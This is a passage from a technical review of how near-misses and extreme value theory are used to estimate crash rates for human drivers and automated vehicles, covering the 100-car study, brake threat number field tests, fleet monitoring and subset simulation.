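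Two filters kept slow near-misses out of the estimate. First, a year of video from 100 cars was too much to watch, so software searched the sensor data for signs of an emergency, and people reviewed only the more than 110,000 moments it flagged. Braking counted as a sign if it reached 0.6 g (about 6 m/s²), or 0.5 g with a TTC of four seconds or less. Braking between 0.4 and 0.5 g counted only if the TTC was four seconds or less and the vehicle ahead was within 100 feet. Second, the reviewers accepted an event as a near-miss only if somebody had braked, steered or accelerated close to the limits of the vehicle.

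Drivers in a queue rarely need to brake that hard. A car moving at 2 m/s and braking at 0.2 g stops in about a metre, so its driver can stop just short of the car ahead without setting off the trigger. If the driver doesn't notice the gap closing, the cars bump, and the jolt can set off the trigger. The recordings therefore probably included most bumps in queues but few similar near-misses.

The other filter was the radar, which gave a usable TTC for only 8% of the near-misses, none of them in stop-and-start traffic. Jonasson and colleagues corrected for one effect of selection. A near-miss has a TTC above zero by definition, so they fitted the GEV distribution on the condition that no crash had occurred. This correction accounts for missing crashes that belong to the same distribution as the near-misses, but not for the missing stop-and-start traffic.

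The 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.09 crashes did not reveal the problem. Its width depends on how precisely the 29 near-misses determine the curve, and the calculation assumes that crashes lie on that curve. The quantile plot did not reveal the problem either, because it compares the curve with the same 29 near-misses. A thousand more near-misses at higher speeds would have narrowed the interval without adding information about queues.

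The difference in speed doesn't explain the whole error. Two crashes remain after excluding those in stop-and-start traffic. If the expected number were 0.09, the chance of two or more would be about 0.4%. But a shape parameter of zero is also consistent with the 29 near-misses, and it gives 1.25 expected crashes, in which case two would not be unusual. Jonasson and colleagues tentatively suggest that near-misses may still resemble crashes at similar speeds.

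Jonasson and Rootzén also conclude that the rear-end crashes in this study have little relevance for improving road safety. Someone who wants to prevent injuries may well learn more from an emergency stop at high speed than from a minor collision in queuing traffic. However, this doesn't make the estimate any more accurate, because it was meant to include those minor collisions.

### The evasion objection

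Better triggers and radar would not answer a more basic objection, which is that a near-miss is an encounter in which evasion worked, while a crash is one in which it failed or never began. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, give this idea a mathematical form, and Davis, Hourdos and colleagues (2011), in *Outline for a causal model of traffic conflicts and crashes*, take it further. The argument runs as follows:

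1. An encounter has starting conditions, such as the speeds and the gap, and an evasive action, such as how hard the driver behind brakes.
2. For any starting conditions in which a crash is avoidable, there is a weakest action that prevents it, and any stronger action prevents it too.
3. In a near-miss, the driver did at least that much. In a crash, the driver did less, or nothing.
4. The crash rate therefore depends on how often each set of conditions occurs and on how often drivers then do too little.
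5. Near-misses include only drivers who did enough. They show how often drivers do too little only if the same distribution of responses covers both groups.

Let Uⱼ be the starting conditions in which the weakest sufficient action is xⱼ. The probability of a crash is then

P(crash) = Σⱼ P(Uⱼ) × P(x < xⱼ | Uⱼ)

plus the probability of conditions in which no action would be enough. Near-misses provide information about P(Uⱼ). The other factor, the chance that the action x falls short of xⱼ, has to come from knowledge of how drivers respond.

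The first three premises are close to definitions, although the second can fail if a sharper swerve takes a car into another lane. The dispute is over the fifth. The model allows drivers who do too little to be a separate group, but doesn't require it. If they are, the limit theorem behind extreme value theory gives less assurance, because the limiting distribution for a mixture of groups can depend on the groups and their proportions. Davis and colleagues cite a 1996 attempt in which Campbell, Joksch and Green fitted extreme value distributions to three measures of ordinary car-following. All three fits gave crashes a probability of zero. Campbell and his co-authors warned that the method is valid only if crashes and non-crashes come from the same distribution.

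Davis and colleagues also show that a small margin does not always mean danger. They reconstructed five encounters on a Minnesota freeway in which the driver behind stopped in time. For each one, they calculated the braking needed to avoid a crash and the chance that a surprised driver would have braked less than that, based on earlier braking tests. The table converts their figures to metric units:

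| Encounter | Braking needed | Braking used | Chance that a surprised driver would have crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 m/s² | 1.98 m/s² | 0 |
| 2 | 3.47 m/s² | 3.84 m/s² | 0 |
| 3 | 3.90 m/s² | 4.33 m/s² | 0 |
| 4 | 4.39 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 0.004 |
| 5 | 5.21 m/s² | 5.27 m/s² | 0.138 |

The first and last drivers both braked only slightly harder than they had to, but the first could easily have braked much harder. The last was already braking about as hard as surprised drivers usually do, and that encounter accounts for 97% of the 0.142 expected crashes.

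### How drivers respond in crashes and near-misses

Guo and colleagues report that in the 100-car study, when the danger was a vehicle ahead, nine of the 14 drivers who crashed and whose response is known did nothing to avoid the crash. All 377 drivers in the comparable near-misses reacted. But part of this difference follows from the definition of a near-miss, which requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre. If a driver was looking at a phone and the car ahead moved off in time, the event did not count as a near-miss because nobody made such a manoeuvre.

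Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, had a larger sample of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-misses, mostly from SHRP2 and the rest from cameras in commercial fleets. They analysed 99 of the crashes and 224 of the near-misses. Drivers braked in 96% of these events overall and in 90% of the crashes. The ten drivers who did nothing all crashed.

Drivers who braked behaved similarly in crashes and near-misses. Markkula and colleagues measured urgency by how quickly the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view, which is roughly one divided by the TTC. In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road when a collision was about five seconds away or less. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average. Car drivers also increased their braking faster in more urgent situations, whether or not they went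 on to crash. The two groups differed in maximum braking, which rose with urgency in car drivers' near-misses but hardly at all in crashes.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the evasion objection. In most of these crashes, the driver did begin to evade but seems to have started from a worse position than in a near-miss, often because they looked back at the road too late. Drivers also look away in near-misses. Of the 29 near-misses behind the 100-car estimate, 25 had usable video, and in 12 of those the driver was looking away at the critical moment. As such glances get longer, near-misses could plausibly turn into crashes by small steps, as extrapolation requires.

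Drivers who never respond remain a separate problem. The events that Markkula and colleagues excluded include 11 in which the driver's eyes were still off the road at the collision or closest point, and 13 in which the driver's eyes were closed. Seventeen of the excluded events were crashes. The share of crashes with no response would be 23% (27 of 116) if no driver responded in those 17, and 9% if every driver did. Both figures are far below the nine in 14 from the 100-car study, possibly because the fleet sample left out events below 15 km/h.

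Markkula and colleagues also say that their data may have selection bias. Drivers who noticed the danger earlier could brake gently, so their encounters never counted as near-misses. The similarity between the two groups therefore applies to drivers who noticed the danger late, and it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Crashes with no precursor

Some failures give no warning, such as when a driver never looks up or an automated vehicle never detects an obstacle. These failures can cause most crashes even if they are rare.

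Suppose a fleet has 100,000 encounters in which the vehicle ahead slows down. The driver is watching in 99,900 of them. The lowest TTC falls below one second in 999 of these, and the number falls tenfold with each third of a second closer to zero, which leaves one crash. In the other 100 encounters, the driver never looks up, so the outcome depends on whether the vehicle ahead moves off in time. Twenty of these drivers crash, and ten escape with lowest TTCs spread evenly between zero and one second.

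| | Driver watching | Driver never looks up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 99,900 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Near-misses with under 1 second to spare | 998 | 10 | 1,008 |
| Near-misses with under a third of a second to spare | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Crashes | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The drivers who never look up have 1% of the near-misses and 95% of the crashes. An analyst who fits a curve to the near-misses will estimate about one crash instead of 21, and the fit will look good. Even among the very closest near-misses, the curve for watchful drivers predicts nine events and there are 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the fleet records events only when somebody brakes hard, the data will not include the ten near-misses in which the driver never looked up.

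More driving would make the surplus of very close near-misses easier to detect, but it would not give the right crash rate. The ratio of 20 crashes to 10 lucky escapes depends on how the vehicles ahead happened to move, so it can't be worked out from how close the near-misses were. Comparisons before and after a change can be wrong too. If better brakes halved both the near-misses and the crashes of watchful drivers, total near-misses would fall by almost half, but total crashes by only 2%.

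The 100-car data contain real mismatches of this kind, though less extreme. Vehicles in the next lane were involved in 115 of the 761 near-misses, but in only one of the 69 crashes. Events involving no other vehicle, such as running off the road, made up 6% of near-misses and 35% of crashes. Guo and colleagues also report three crashes but no near-misses while reversing. They think the low speeds make near-misses hard to identify in reversing, so some may have gone unrecorded.

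### Risk factors and crash rates

Guo and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of near-misses, for a different purpose. They wanted to know which conditions make driving more dangerous, and 69 crashes are too few to answer that well. For each condition they calculated an odds ratio, which compares its odds of being present in crashes with its odds in about 17,000 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. Drivers were drowsy in 14 crashes and alert in 55, and drowsy in 599 ordinary moments and alert in 16,745. The odds ratio is (14/55)/(599/16,745) ≈ 7.1. They then repeated the calculation with near-misses added to the crashes:

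| Condition | Crashes only (95% interval) | Crashes and near-misses (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling a phone | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Wet, icy or snowy road | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Any light other than daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

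Adding near-misses made every estimate more precise and every odds ratio smaller. Guo and colleagues conclude that the combined odds ratios are cautious, and that a condition that appears dangerous is at least as dangerous as its odds ratio indicates. A researcher looking for dangerous conditions can reasonably accept smaller odds ratios in return for more precision. Poor light, for instance, became statistically significant only with the near-misses included.

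The size of the bias depends on how a condition affects evasion. A slippery road makes dangerous encounters both more frequent and harder to escape. Near-misses alone give an odds ratio of 1.44 for bad road surfaces. Such roads also had 2.2 times as many crashes per near-miss as dry ones, and multiplying the two gives the 3.11 found for crashes. The combined estimate mostly leaves out the second effect because near-misses outnumber crashes by 11 to one, and its interval of 1.28 to 1.90 excludes 3.11.

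Near-misses can also overstate a condition's relative risk, which weakens the claim that combined figures are always cautious. Guo and colleagues give counts for traffic density, which was not among the five conditions in the table. There were 41 crashes and 244 near-misses in free-flowing traffic, compared with seven crashes and 191 near-misses in denser but stable traffic. Relative to free flow, the denser traffic would look 4.6 times as dangerous when judged by near-misses as when judged by crashes. Guo and colleagues suggest that drivers in dense traffic are more vigilant, which would explain why fewer of their near-misses become crashes.

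Guo and colleagues don't regard the missing reactions as a reason to reject near-misses, because they think a crash is caused by whatever starts the dangerous encounter and the driver's last response only decides how it ends. That view is defensible for finding risk factors, but not for estimating a crash rate, which depends on how encounters end. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on road segments, likewise notes that the validity of a surrogate measure depends on the purpose of the research.

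There is also good evidence that near-misses identify risky drivers. Across 234 drivers in the 100-car study, each additional near-miss was associated with 23% more expected crashes, so a driver with five more near-misses would be expected to have nearly three times as many crashes. The very high correlations Guo and colleagues report across driving conditions are less informative. Near-misses account for 99% of the variation in crashes across types of road surface, but mainly because most driving, and so most crashes and near-misses, happens on dry roads. The number of crashes per near-miss still ranged from 0.08 on dry roads to 1 on snow, although snowy roads had only four crashes and four near-misses.

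The newest evidence comes from *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a report from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence at Virginia Tech. Reviewers rated the severity of 2,000 near-misses from SHRP2 by hand, and researchers compared them with crashes and with ordinary driving. The researchers concluded that near-misses are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but left better surrogates for extreme crashes to future research. They compared characteristics and contributing factors, so the results support using near-misses to research risk factors. They did not test whether near-misses can be used to calculate the number of crashes.

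### Remedies and what they cost

An analyst can fit a separate curve for each type of crash, so that emergency stops on a fast road are not used to estimate the rate of bumps in a queue. Each curve then has a smaller sample. Dividing near-misses into four equal groups roughly doubles the standard error of each shape parameter, and the groups are seldom equal. In the 100-car study, the vehicle ahead had been standing for more than two seconds in seven crashes and 44 near-misses. If 8% of those near-misses had usable radar, the analyst would have three or four. To collect 30, the study would have needed about nine times as much driving, or radar that worked far more often. An analyst also cannot fit a separate curve for a type of crash that has no recorded near-misses.

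Another remedy is to use measures that reflect severity as well as closeness. An analyst might fit speed and TTC together, or estimate only crashes above a certain speed, which would exclude the bumps. But fewer near-misses are extreme on both measures, and there are fewer crashes to check the result against. In the 100-car study, only one of the 15 crashes into a vehicle ahead caused an injury or set off an airbag. Human reviewers can consider more than speed, but NSTSCE's *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) notes that near-misses are difficult to rate because there is no impact to measure. Reference materials and training improved agreement between raters but added work for each event.

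Davis and colleagues dealt with severity more directly on the Minnesota freeway by estimating the probability that each near-miss would have been a crash. Their method requires the full path of both vehicles and separate evidence on how hard drivers brake when surprised. That evidence came from tests, so it probably doesn't represent drivers who fall asleep.

Wider recording triggers would capture the slow near-misses and the lucky escapes, especially if the trigger were a short TTC instead of hard braking. Reviewing the recordings takes a lot of work, and the 100-car study's triggers were already loose enough that reviewers examined about 130 moments for every crash or near-miss they found. Software could remove the need for a trigger by calculating the TTC throughout every drive, but only with sensors that work reliably at short range and low speed.

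Researchers can also use crash records from other sources. *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes* (2020) combines a crash database with near-misses recorded by cyclists, using exposure to make the two comparable. It describes the relation between near-misses and crashes as still unknown. Crash records can reveal types of crash that never appear among near-misses, but a new kind of vehicle doesn't have such records yet.

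For crashes without precursors, it may be better to measure the cause than the near-miss. Jonasson and colleagues studied how long drivers look away from the road, using 19,616 six-second samples from the 100-car study, 4,582 of which contained at least one such glance. Their simplest model, an exponential distribution, implies that glances last 1.1 seconds on average and that one in a thousand lasts longer than 7.5 seconds. The 7.5-second figure is an extrapolation, because a six-second sample cannot show the whole of a longer glance. They suggest fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the long glances instead. To estimate crashes from glances, an analyst would also need to know how often the vehicle ahead brakes during one. Multiplying the two frequencies would probably overestimate crashes, since most drivers try to look away when the road ahead seems clear.

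## What has the method shown about automated vehicles?

Some extreme value studies try to estimate how often an automated system will crash, while others use automated vehicles' sensors to measure how dangerous a road is for everyone on it. However, the most detailed work on testing automated systems used data from cars with human drivers.

### A field test with human drivers

*TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) describes a project by Volvo Cars, the software company Zenuity and Chalmers University of Technology. The researchers wanted to estimate an automated vehicle's crash rate from a field test of feasible length. They studied human drivers so that they could compare their estimates with existing crash statistics. They considered only rear-end crashes in which the test car would hit the vehicle ahead.

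A radar and a camera at the front of each car tracked the vehicles ahead 40 times a second. At each moment, the researchers calculated the time to collision (TTC) and the brake threat number (BTN) for the most threatening vehicle. They kept only the most extreme values, or peaks, that were at least 30 seconds apart, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the peaks beyond a threshold.

In the larger of their two tests, their BTN also allowed for braking by the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle slows at a rate b, the required deceleration is

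a = b + Δv² / (2d)

They divided this by 9.82 m/s², the deceleration they assumed for full braking. On a wet road where full braking achieves only half that deceleration, the true BTN would be twice the calculated value.

*Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2016) reported the first test, which covered 21,000 km, mainly in Sweden. With time to collision (TTC) as the threat measure, the fitted curve ended more than a second short of contact, even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval, implying that the cars would never have a rear-end crash. With the brake threat number (BTN), the curve reached the crash boundary, and the lower limit for the average distance between crashes was 120,000 km.

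The second test covered 250,000 km, mainly in Germany and Sweden, and produced about 140,000 peaks of TTC and 130,000 of BTN. TTC failed again because none of the fitted curves reached zero, and driving twelve times as far only made the wrong answer more certain. The three automatic rules for choosing a threshold all gave values between 2.43 and 2.48 seconds, and the fitted shape parameters lay between −0.17 and −0.19.

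The likely reason is that a given TTC is less dangerous at low speed. In most of the 1,000 encounters with the lowest TTC, the test car was moving slower than 10 m/s. Drivers in slow traffic get close to one another but rarely closer than a certain margin, so the lowest TTC values bunch together and the fitted tail ends early. Almost none of the 1,000 encounters with the highest BTN happened at such speeds. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) concludes that BTN suits extrapolation better because it measures how close the car is to the point where braking can no longer prevent a crash.

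They also suggest that TTC may have contributed to the failure in the 100-car study. That is plausible, but using BTN instead would not have solved the problem, because most of those crashes happened in stop-and-start traffic, and very few of the highest BTN values come from such traffic.

### One data set, several crash rates

The researchers compared their BTN estimates with German statistics for 2014. People drove about 740 billion km in Germany that year and had 2.4 million crashes, of which 16%, or 384,000, were rear-end crashes. That is one rear-end crash per 1.93 million km. The researchers doubled the distance to 3.85 million km, reasoning that drivers cause only half of the rear-end crashes they are in.

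The doubling appears to be a mistake. A rear-end crash normally has one striking vehicle, so 384,000 crashes mean about 384,000 striking vehicles. Halving that figure would be right if it counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The appropriate benchmark is therefore about 1.9 million km. The American figures that the researchers cite in support, 2.2 to 3.5 million km, include the same doubling.

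The estimates themselves varied far more than this, depending on the threshold. The next table combines results from Åsljung and Fredriksson with those in Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, which used the same field test:

| BTN threshold | Peaks above it | Estimated distance between crashes | Lower end of 90% interval |
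|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | 5,429 | 3 million km | 1.22 million km |
| 0.206 | – | 1.5 million km | – |
| 0.26 | – | 5.7 million km | 0.83 million km |
| 0.337 | 176 | far above 3.85 million km | 3.74 million km |
| 0.351 | about 130 | over 10 billion km | 2.8 million km |

Raising the threshold from 0.206 to 0.351 multiplied the estimated distance by more than 6,000. The test drivers seem about as safe as average German drivers at the lower thresholds, but at the higher ones they would almost never collide with anyone.

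The researchers point out that 3.85 million km lies inside the 90% interval for every threshold. A benchmark of 1.9 million km lies below the intervals for the two highest thresholds. The test drivers may have been safer than average, since they were trained and rested, as the researchers say. The absence of crashes in the test does not show whether they were, because an average driver would be expected to have only 0.13 such crashes in 250,000 km.

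The fits with low thresholds look unreliable for two reasons. First, the shape parameter should stay roughly constant above a valid threshold, but it fell from 0.10 at a threshold of 0.170 to −0.09 at 0.337. The standard error of the second value is about 0.07, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Second, observed BTN values above 0.4 were lower than the low-threshold curves predicted, and several bunched near 0.55. The researchers suggest that people drive differently once a situation becomes critical and brake hard enough to stop the BTN from rising further.

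However, only the low thresholds agree with the crash statistics, which the researchers treat as a possible sign that a low threshold is suitable. That reasoning has the same weakness as Farah and Azevedo's choice of 0.25 seconds in the driving simulator, because it uses the known crash rate to select the model. A developer testing a new automated system would have no crash rate to guide the choice. The data would support both one crash per 1.5 million km and one per 10 billion km, and the developer would have to choose on statistical grounds alone.

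Even the agreement at low thresholds may be partly a coincidence. The German statistics include crashes in slow traffic, while the highest BTN values come mostly from faster driving. An estimate can match the total number of crashes even if the near-misses used to calculate it don't resemble those crashes.

### How much driving does the method save?

Åsljung and Fredriksson calculate that extreme value theory needed 1/45 as much driving as counting crashes. With the threshold of 0.337, 250,000 km of driving was enough for them to be 95% confident that the distance between crashes exceeded 3.74 million km. Counting would take 11.2 million crash-free kilometres to show the same thing, because zero crashes in m kilometres limits the rate to 3/m.

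The threshold affects the reduction in test driving as much as it affects the estimate. With a threshold of 0.26, the lower limit on the distance between crashes was 830,000 km. Showing the same limit from crash-free driving alone would take 2.5 million km, ten times the distance the method used. With a threshold of 0.170, it would take about fifteen times the distance. The largest reduction comes from a fit to 176 peaks, which gives a central estimate of the distance between crashes so long that the researchers attribute it to the drivers' skill.

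The fit with a threshold of 0.170 gave an estimate of 3 million km between crashes, with a 90% interval from 1.22 to 8.38 million km. To get a similar interval from a crash count, a fleet would have to drive 15 million km and have five crashes. That is about 60 times the distance driven to collect the data for the fit.

The method needs less driving data partly because it relies on the assumption that the fitted curve continues in the same way up to a BTN of 1. The estimates differ depending on the threshold, which shows how much that assumption can matter.

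The saving in distance matters less for a very large fleet. At its pace in spring 2026, Waymo's fleet would drive 250,000 km in about seven hours and 11.2 million km in less than two weeks. A developer with 20 test cars that each cover 400 km a day would need about a month for the shorter distance and almost four years for the longer one. The method is thus most useful before a large release, or for crashes so severe that even a large fleet has few of them. However, the TRUST-ME estimates do not distinguish severe crashes from minor ones.

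### Monitoring a fleet after release

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but is not good enough. A developer using it sets an acceptable level of risk and a test target that would show the system meets that level. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) gives the example of fewer than one crash per million hours, which three million crash-free hours would show with 95% confidence. A system can pass its tests and still be less safe than it should be. The standard also calls for monitoring after release, but does not explain how to do it efficiently.

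The simplest way to check whether a fleet is safe enough is to count its crashes, but then crashes have to happen before anybody can react. Suppose a fleet should have at most one crash per million kilometres but has one per 200,000. After 600,000 km, it will have had three on average. A fleet at the target rate would have three or more in that distance only 2.3% of the time, so three crashes would give the operator good reason to stop. Two crashes in 400,000 km would be weaker evidence, since a fleet at the target rate would have at least that many about 6% of the time.

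Åsljung proposes a monitor based on near-misses. As the fleet drives, the operator would fit an extreme value distribution to its near-misses, estimate the mean time between failures and test whether the system meets its target. If it doesn't, the operator would withdraw the system.

Testing a fleet repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If an operator checks a safe fleet five times and accepts a 5% risk each time, the overall risk is about 14%. To limit this risk, Åsljung uses sequential tests, which demand stronger evidence at each check. Medical researchers do the same when they check a drug trial before it ends.

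Åsljung tested the monitor in simulation on adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. This system keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and in the simulation other cars cut in front of it. The monitor stopped unsafe versions much sooner than counting failures did, which greatly reduced the risk from releasing them. This study tested the automated system itself, and the simulation supplied failures to compare with. But extrapolation is more likely to work in a simulation with one kind of encounter, because near-misses and crashes then have similar causes. He lists a larger field test as the next step.

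The simulations also showed that the results depend heavily on how a failure is defined. BTN is normally predictive, calculated as if both vehicles will keep their current acceleration, and a value of 1 or more counts as a failure. Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead, 7 m/s slower and braking at 5 m/s². The required deceleration is 5 + 7²/(2 × 5) = 9.9 m/s², which gives a BTN of 1.01. If the driver ahead releases the brake at once, a deceleration of 4.9 m/s² is enough and the BTN is only 0.50, so the predictive measure would have recorded a failure when a crash was fairly easy to avoid.

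Åsljung therefore also calculated BTN afterwards, from what the other vehicle actually did. This retrospective measure gave a quarter as many failures as the predictive one. A system that must warn a driver cannot use it, because it depends on what happens next, but a fleet monitor can calculate it from recordings. Both measures reduced the risk from unsafe releases by a similar amount, and the retrospective one was less likely to make a safe system look unsafe.

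Because of the fourfold difference, a developer who publishes the predictive crash rate based on BTN may overstate the danger, at least where vehicles cut in, and two developers who use different versions of BTN cannot compare their results.

### Subset simulation

Åsljung's thesis also covers subset simulation, a method that uses near-misses to find crashes in a simulator instead of extrapolating to them. It works as follows:

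1. Simulate N randomly chosen scenarios and measure how close each one comes to a crash.
2. Keep a fixed share p₀ of them, those that came closest.
3. Make small random changes to the kept scenarios, and accept a new scenario only if it falls within the same range of closeness.
4. Repeat the selection until a substantial number of scenarios end in a crash.

If N_f of the last N scenarios are crashes after k rounds of selection, the probability of a crash is

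P = p₀ᵏ × N_f / N

Suppose a search uses 1,000 scenarios and keeps one tenth of them in each round of selection, and that after five rounds 300 of the 1,000 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is then 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three crashes per million scenarios. Each round reuses the 100 scenarios it kept and simulates 900 new ones, so the search takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 simulations. Drawing scenarios at random would take about 333,000 simulations on average to produce one crash.

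Subset simulation requires less of the surrogate measure than extreme value theory does, because the measure only has to rank the scenarios correctly. Squaring every BTN, for example, would leave the same scenarios surviving each round and would not change the estimate. In an extreme value fit, it would change the shape of the tail and probably the estimated crash rate. When Åsljung compared several measures on the simulated cut-ins, all gave results fairly close to the true failure rate. Those based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable did slightly better, but the choice of measure mattered less than it had for the field test.

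Subset simulation avoids the assumption about the tail because it produces crashes and counts them. But it requires a realistic simulator, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues doubt that anyone can show a simulator is realistic. Engineers also cannot use it on real traffic, because they cannot rerun an encounter with the other car half a metre closer.

The measure still has to rank different kinds of scenario correctly by danger. If it scores pedestrian scenarios lower than equally dangerous lane changes, the search will discard the pedestrian scenarios early and underestimate crashes with pedestrians. The search may also discard a scenario that appears harmless until the moment of impact in the first round.

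### Other systems under test

Researchers at KTH in Stockholm and the Volvo Group have continued work on BTN. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* converts near-misses from Volvo cars into a mean time between failures with a confidence interval, as evidence for deciding whether to release a system. The framework is meant for both driver assistance and automated driving, but with driver assistance, the near-misses reflect the driver as well as the system.

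An automated system can also be dangerous when no other vehicle is close. If it brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, it may cause a crash behind the car. In *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions*, Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters (2024) propose a way to estimate how often emergency functions like this one behave hazardously. The usual approach is to drive until the system intervenes and judge each intervention, which takes a great deal of driving because interventions are rare and hazardous ones rarer still.

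Schrimpf and colleagues measure how close the system is to intervening at every moment of the drive. A developer can then set a threshold and also examine the times when the system almost intervened. Engineers judge whether intervening at each of these moments would have been hazardous, and an extreme value estimator extends the results to longer distances.

In this proposal, the emergency function is the system under test, and the event of interest is hazardous behaviour, which need not end in a crash. The proposal measures closeness from the system's decision logic instead of the gap between vehicles, so it can be used to study a fault that ordinary near-misses would not reveal. But most near-interventions may be moments when braking would have been justified, and these provide little information about mistaken interventions. Schrimpf and colleagues mainly derive and demonstrate the measure,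 and leave validating the approach to later work.

### Automated vehicles as sensors

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used recordings from Waymo vehicles to estimate crash risk at six places in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The recordings come from a dataset that Waymo released for research, divided into 20-second segments with ten measurements a second. The near-misses could involve the Waymo vehicle or two human drivers near it, so the result describes the traffic at each place and cannot show how safe Waymo's driving system is.

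The researchers calculated a two-dimensional TTC that allows for steering and acceleration, and took the lowest value for each pair of vehicles as a block maximum. They fitted GEV distributions in a Bayesian hierarchical model, with speed, acceleration and braking as covariates, and defined a crash as a TTC of zero. Allowing the parameters to vary between places improved the deviance information criterion by 6% to 11%. This criterion penalizes complexity and here measures how well the model fits the near-misses, not how well it fits crashes.

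The definition of contact may also cause errors. The TTC formula represents each vehicle as a circle. A circle around a car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide has a radius of about 2.6 metres, so two of these circles touch when the cars' centres are about 5.2 metres apart. The centres of cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are often only 3.5 metres apart, so the formula, taken literally, would classify ordinary overtaking as a collision.

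Short recordings also require a large extrapolation. The researchers scale the risk from the recorded segments up to a year, which contains almost 1.6 million periods of 20 seconds. Waymo removed the exact dates and times from the data to protect privacy, which makes it hard to compare the near-misses with crashes from the same period.

Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, dealt with the shape problem by representing vehicles as rectangles. They used different data, from Argo AI's automated cars, and studied 28 places along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They included near-misses with kerbs and central reservations as well as with other vehicles, which is useful because many severe crashes involve only one vehicle.

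The model's ranking of situations by risk had an area under the ROC curve between 0.75 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Like a correlation, this score does not measure calibration.

The Miami data could not give a crash rate for normal driving, because Argo AI had deliberately selected unusual and busy 11-second scenes, and the researchers then removed those with little interaction. Dividing the estimated crashes by the time in this sample would greatly overstate that rate. The researchers recognise this and describe their result as a measure of risk in safety-critical traffic, not a prediction of observed crashes.

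### Difficulties specific to automated systems

An automated vehicle measures its near-misses with the same sensors it uses to drive. If the sensors do not detect a parked trailer, the vehicle does not brake for it and the software calculates no TTC or BTN. The log shows an empty road until the impact, and if the vehicle happens to pass a few centimetres from the trailer instead, the log has no record of the near-miss.

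The TRUST-ME researchers checked their sensor data by watching video of the 600 most extreme peaks of each measure. This is a good way to remove false near-misses, which an analyst might otherwise mistake for the closest encounters. It cannot find objects the sensors missed, because those objects produced no peak to check. Åsljung writes that measuring missed detections would require a dependable reference sensor, which adds cost and has its own blind spots.

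Åsljung and Fredriksson reply that many faults do affect the measurements. If a system detects objects late, it brakes late, and its BTN rises. They accept that other faults do not, such as the failure of one computer when a second takes over. The car still drives normally, so the loss of safety does not change any measured distance or time. They argue that engineers can deal with such faults separately, because they know the parts of an automated vehicle and can test how often each one fails, which they cannot do for a driver's heart attack.

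The reply is convincing for components with known failure rates but weaker for perception, where the worst failures may involve objects that nobody thought to test. A complete estimate would add the extrapolated crash rate to the separately measured rates of faults that produce no near-misses, but some of those faults may not have been identified.

Automatic emergency braking creates a different problem, because it can change the tail beyond the point where it triggers. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 encounters had a BTN above 0.5, and the estimate was 0.39 crashes. If emergency braking started at a BTN of 0.7 and prevented nine out of ten crashes, the true number would fall to 0.04. But only about 16 of the 200 near-misses exceed 0.7, so the fitted curve would hardly change and the estimate would stay near 0.39.

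A higher threshold could produce the opposite error. Above 0.7, most BTN values would bunch just above the trigger point, because the brakes stop them from rising. A curve fitted to these values might end before it reached 1, which would imply that crashes were impossible, even though the braking fails to prevent one crash in ten.

The bunching in the TRUST-ME data suggests that human drivers already show a similar effect. The researchers expect it to be weaker in automated vehicles, which are never distracted and should respond earlier and more smoothly. But they say the effect could persist if one part of the software handles normal driving and another handles emergencies. They had no data from automated vehicles to test this, and named such a test as the next step.

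New software releases limit how much data an analyst can use, because near-misses from the old version may not represent the new one. A method that needs less driving helps, but the driving must still cover enough weather and traffic conditions. Seven hours of driving by a large fleet might not, because it could all be recorded on one dry afternoon.

Old recordings can only partly replace new driving. The TRUST-ME report explains that engineers can replay them to test a system that rarely intervenes, because such a system hardly affects the traffic around it. An automated vehicle affects that traffic constantly. If the new version had slowed down two seconds earlier, the cars behind and beside it would have behaved differently, and the recording would no longer apply.

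Rear-end crashes also made up only 16% of the German crashes. The BTN in these studies applies only to the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't cover the risk of being hit from behind. A system that brakes sharply for every possible obstacle would have a low BTN and seem safe, although drivers behind might hit it more often.

Åsljung replies that the method works for other kinds of crash if engineers find suitable measures. He and two colleagues also explored a measure of the probability of a collision across many possible futures. It would apply more generally, but it requires a lot of data on how other road users behave in critical situations, and such data is hard to collect. Measures that reflect crash severity remain a task for future research.

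### Replay, track tests and crash reports

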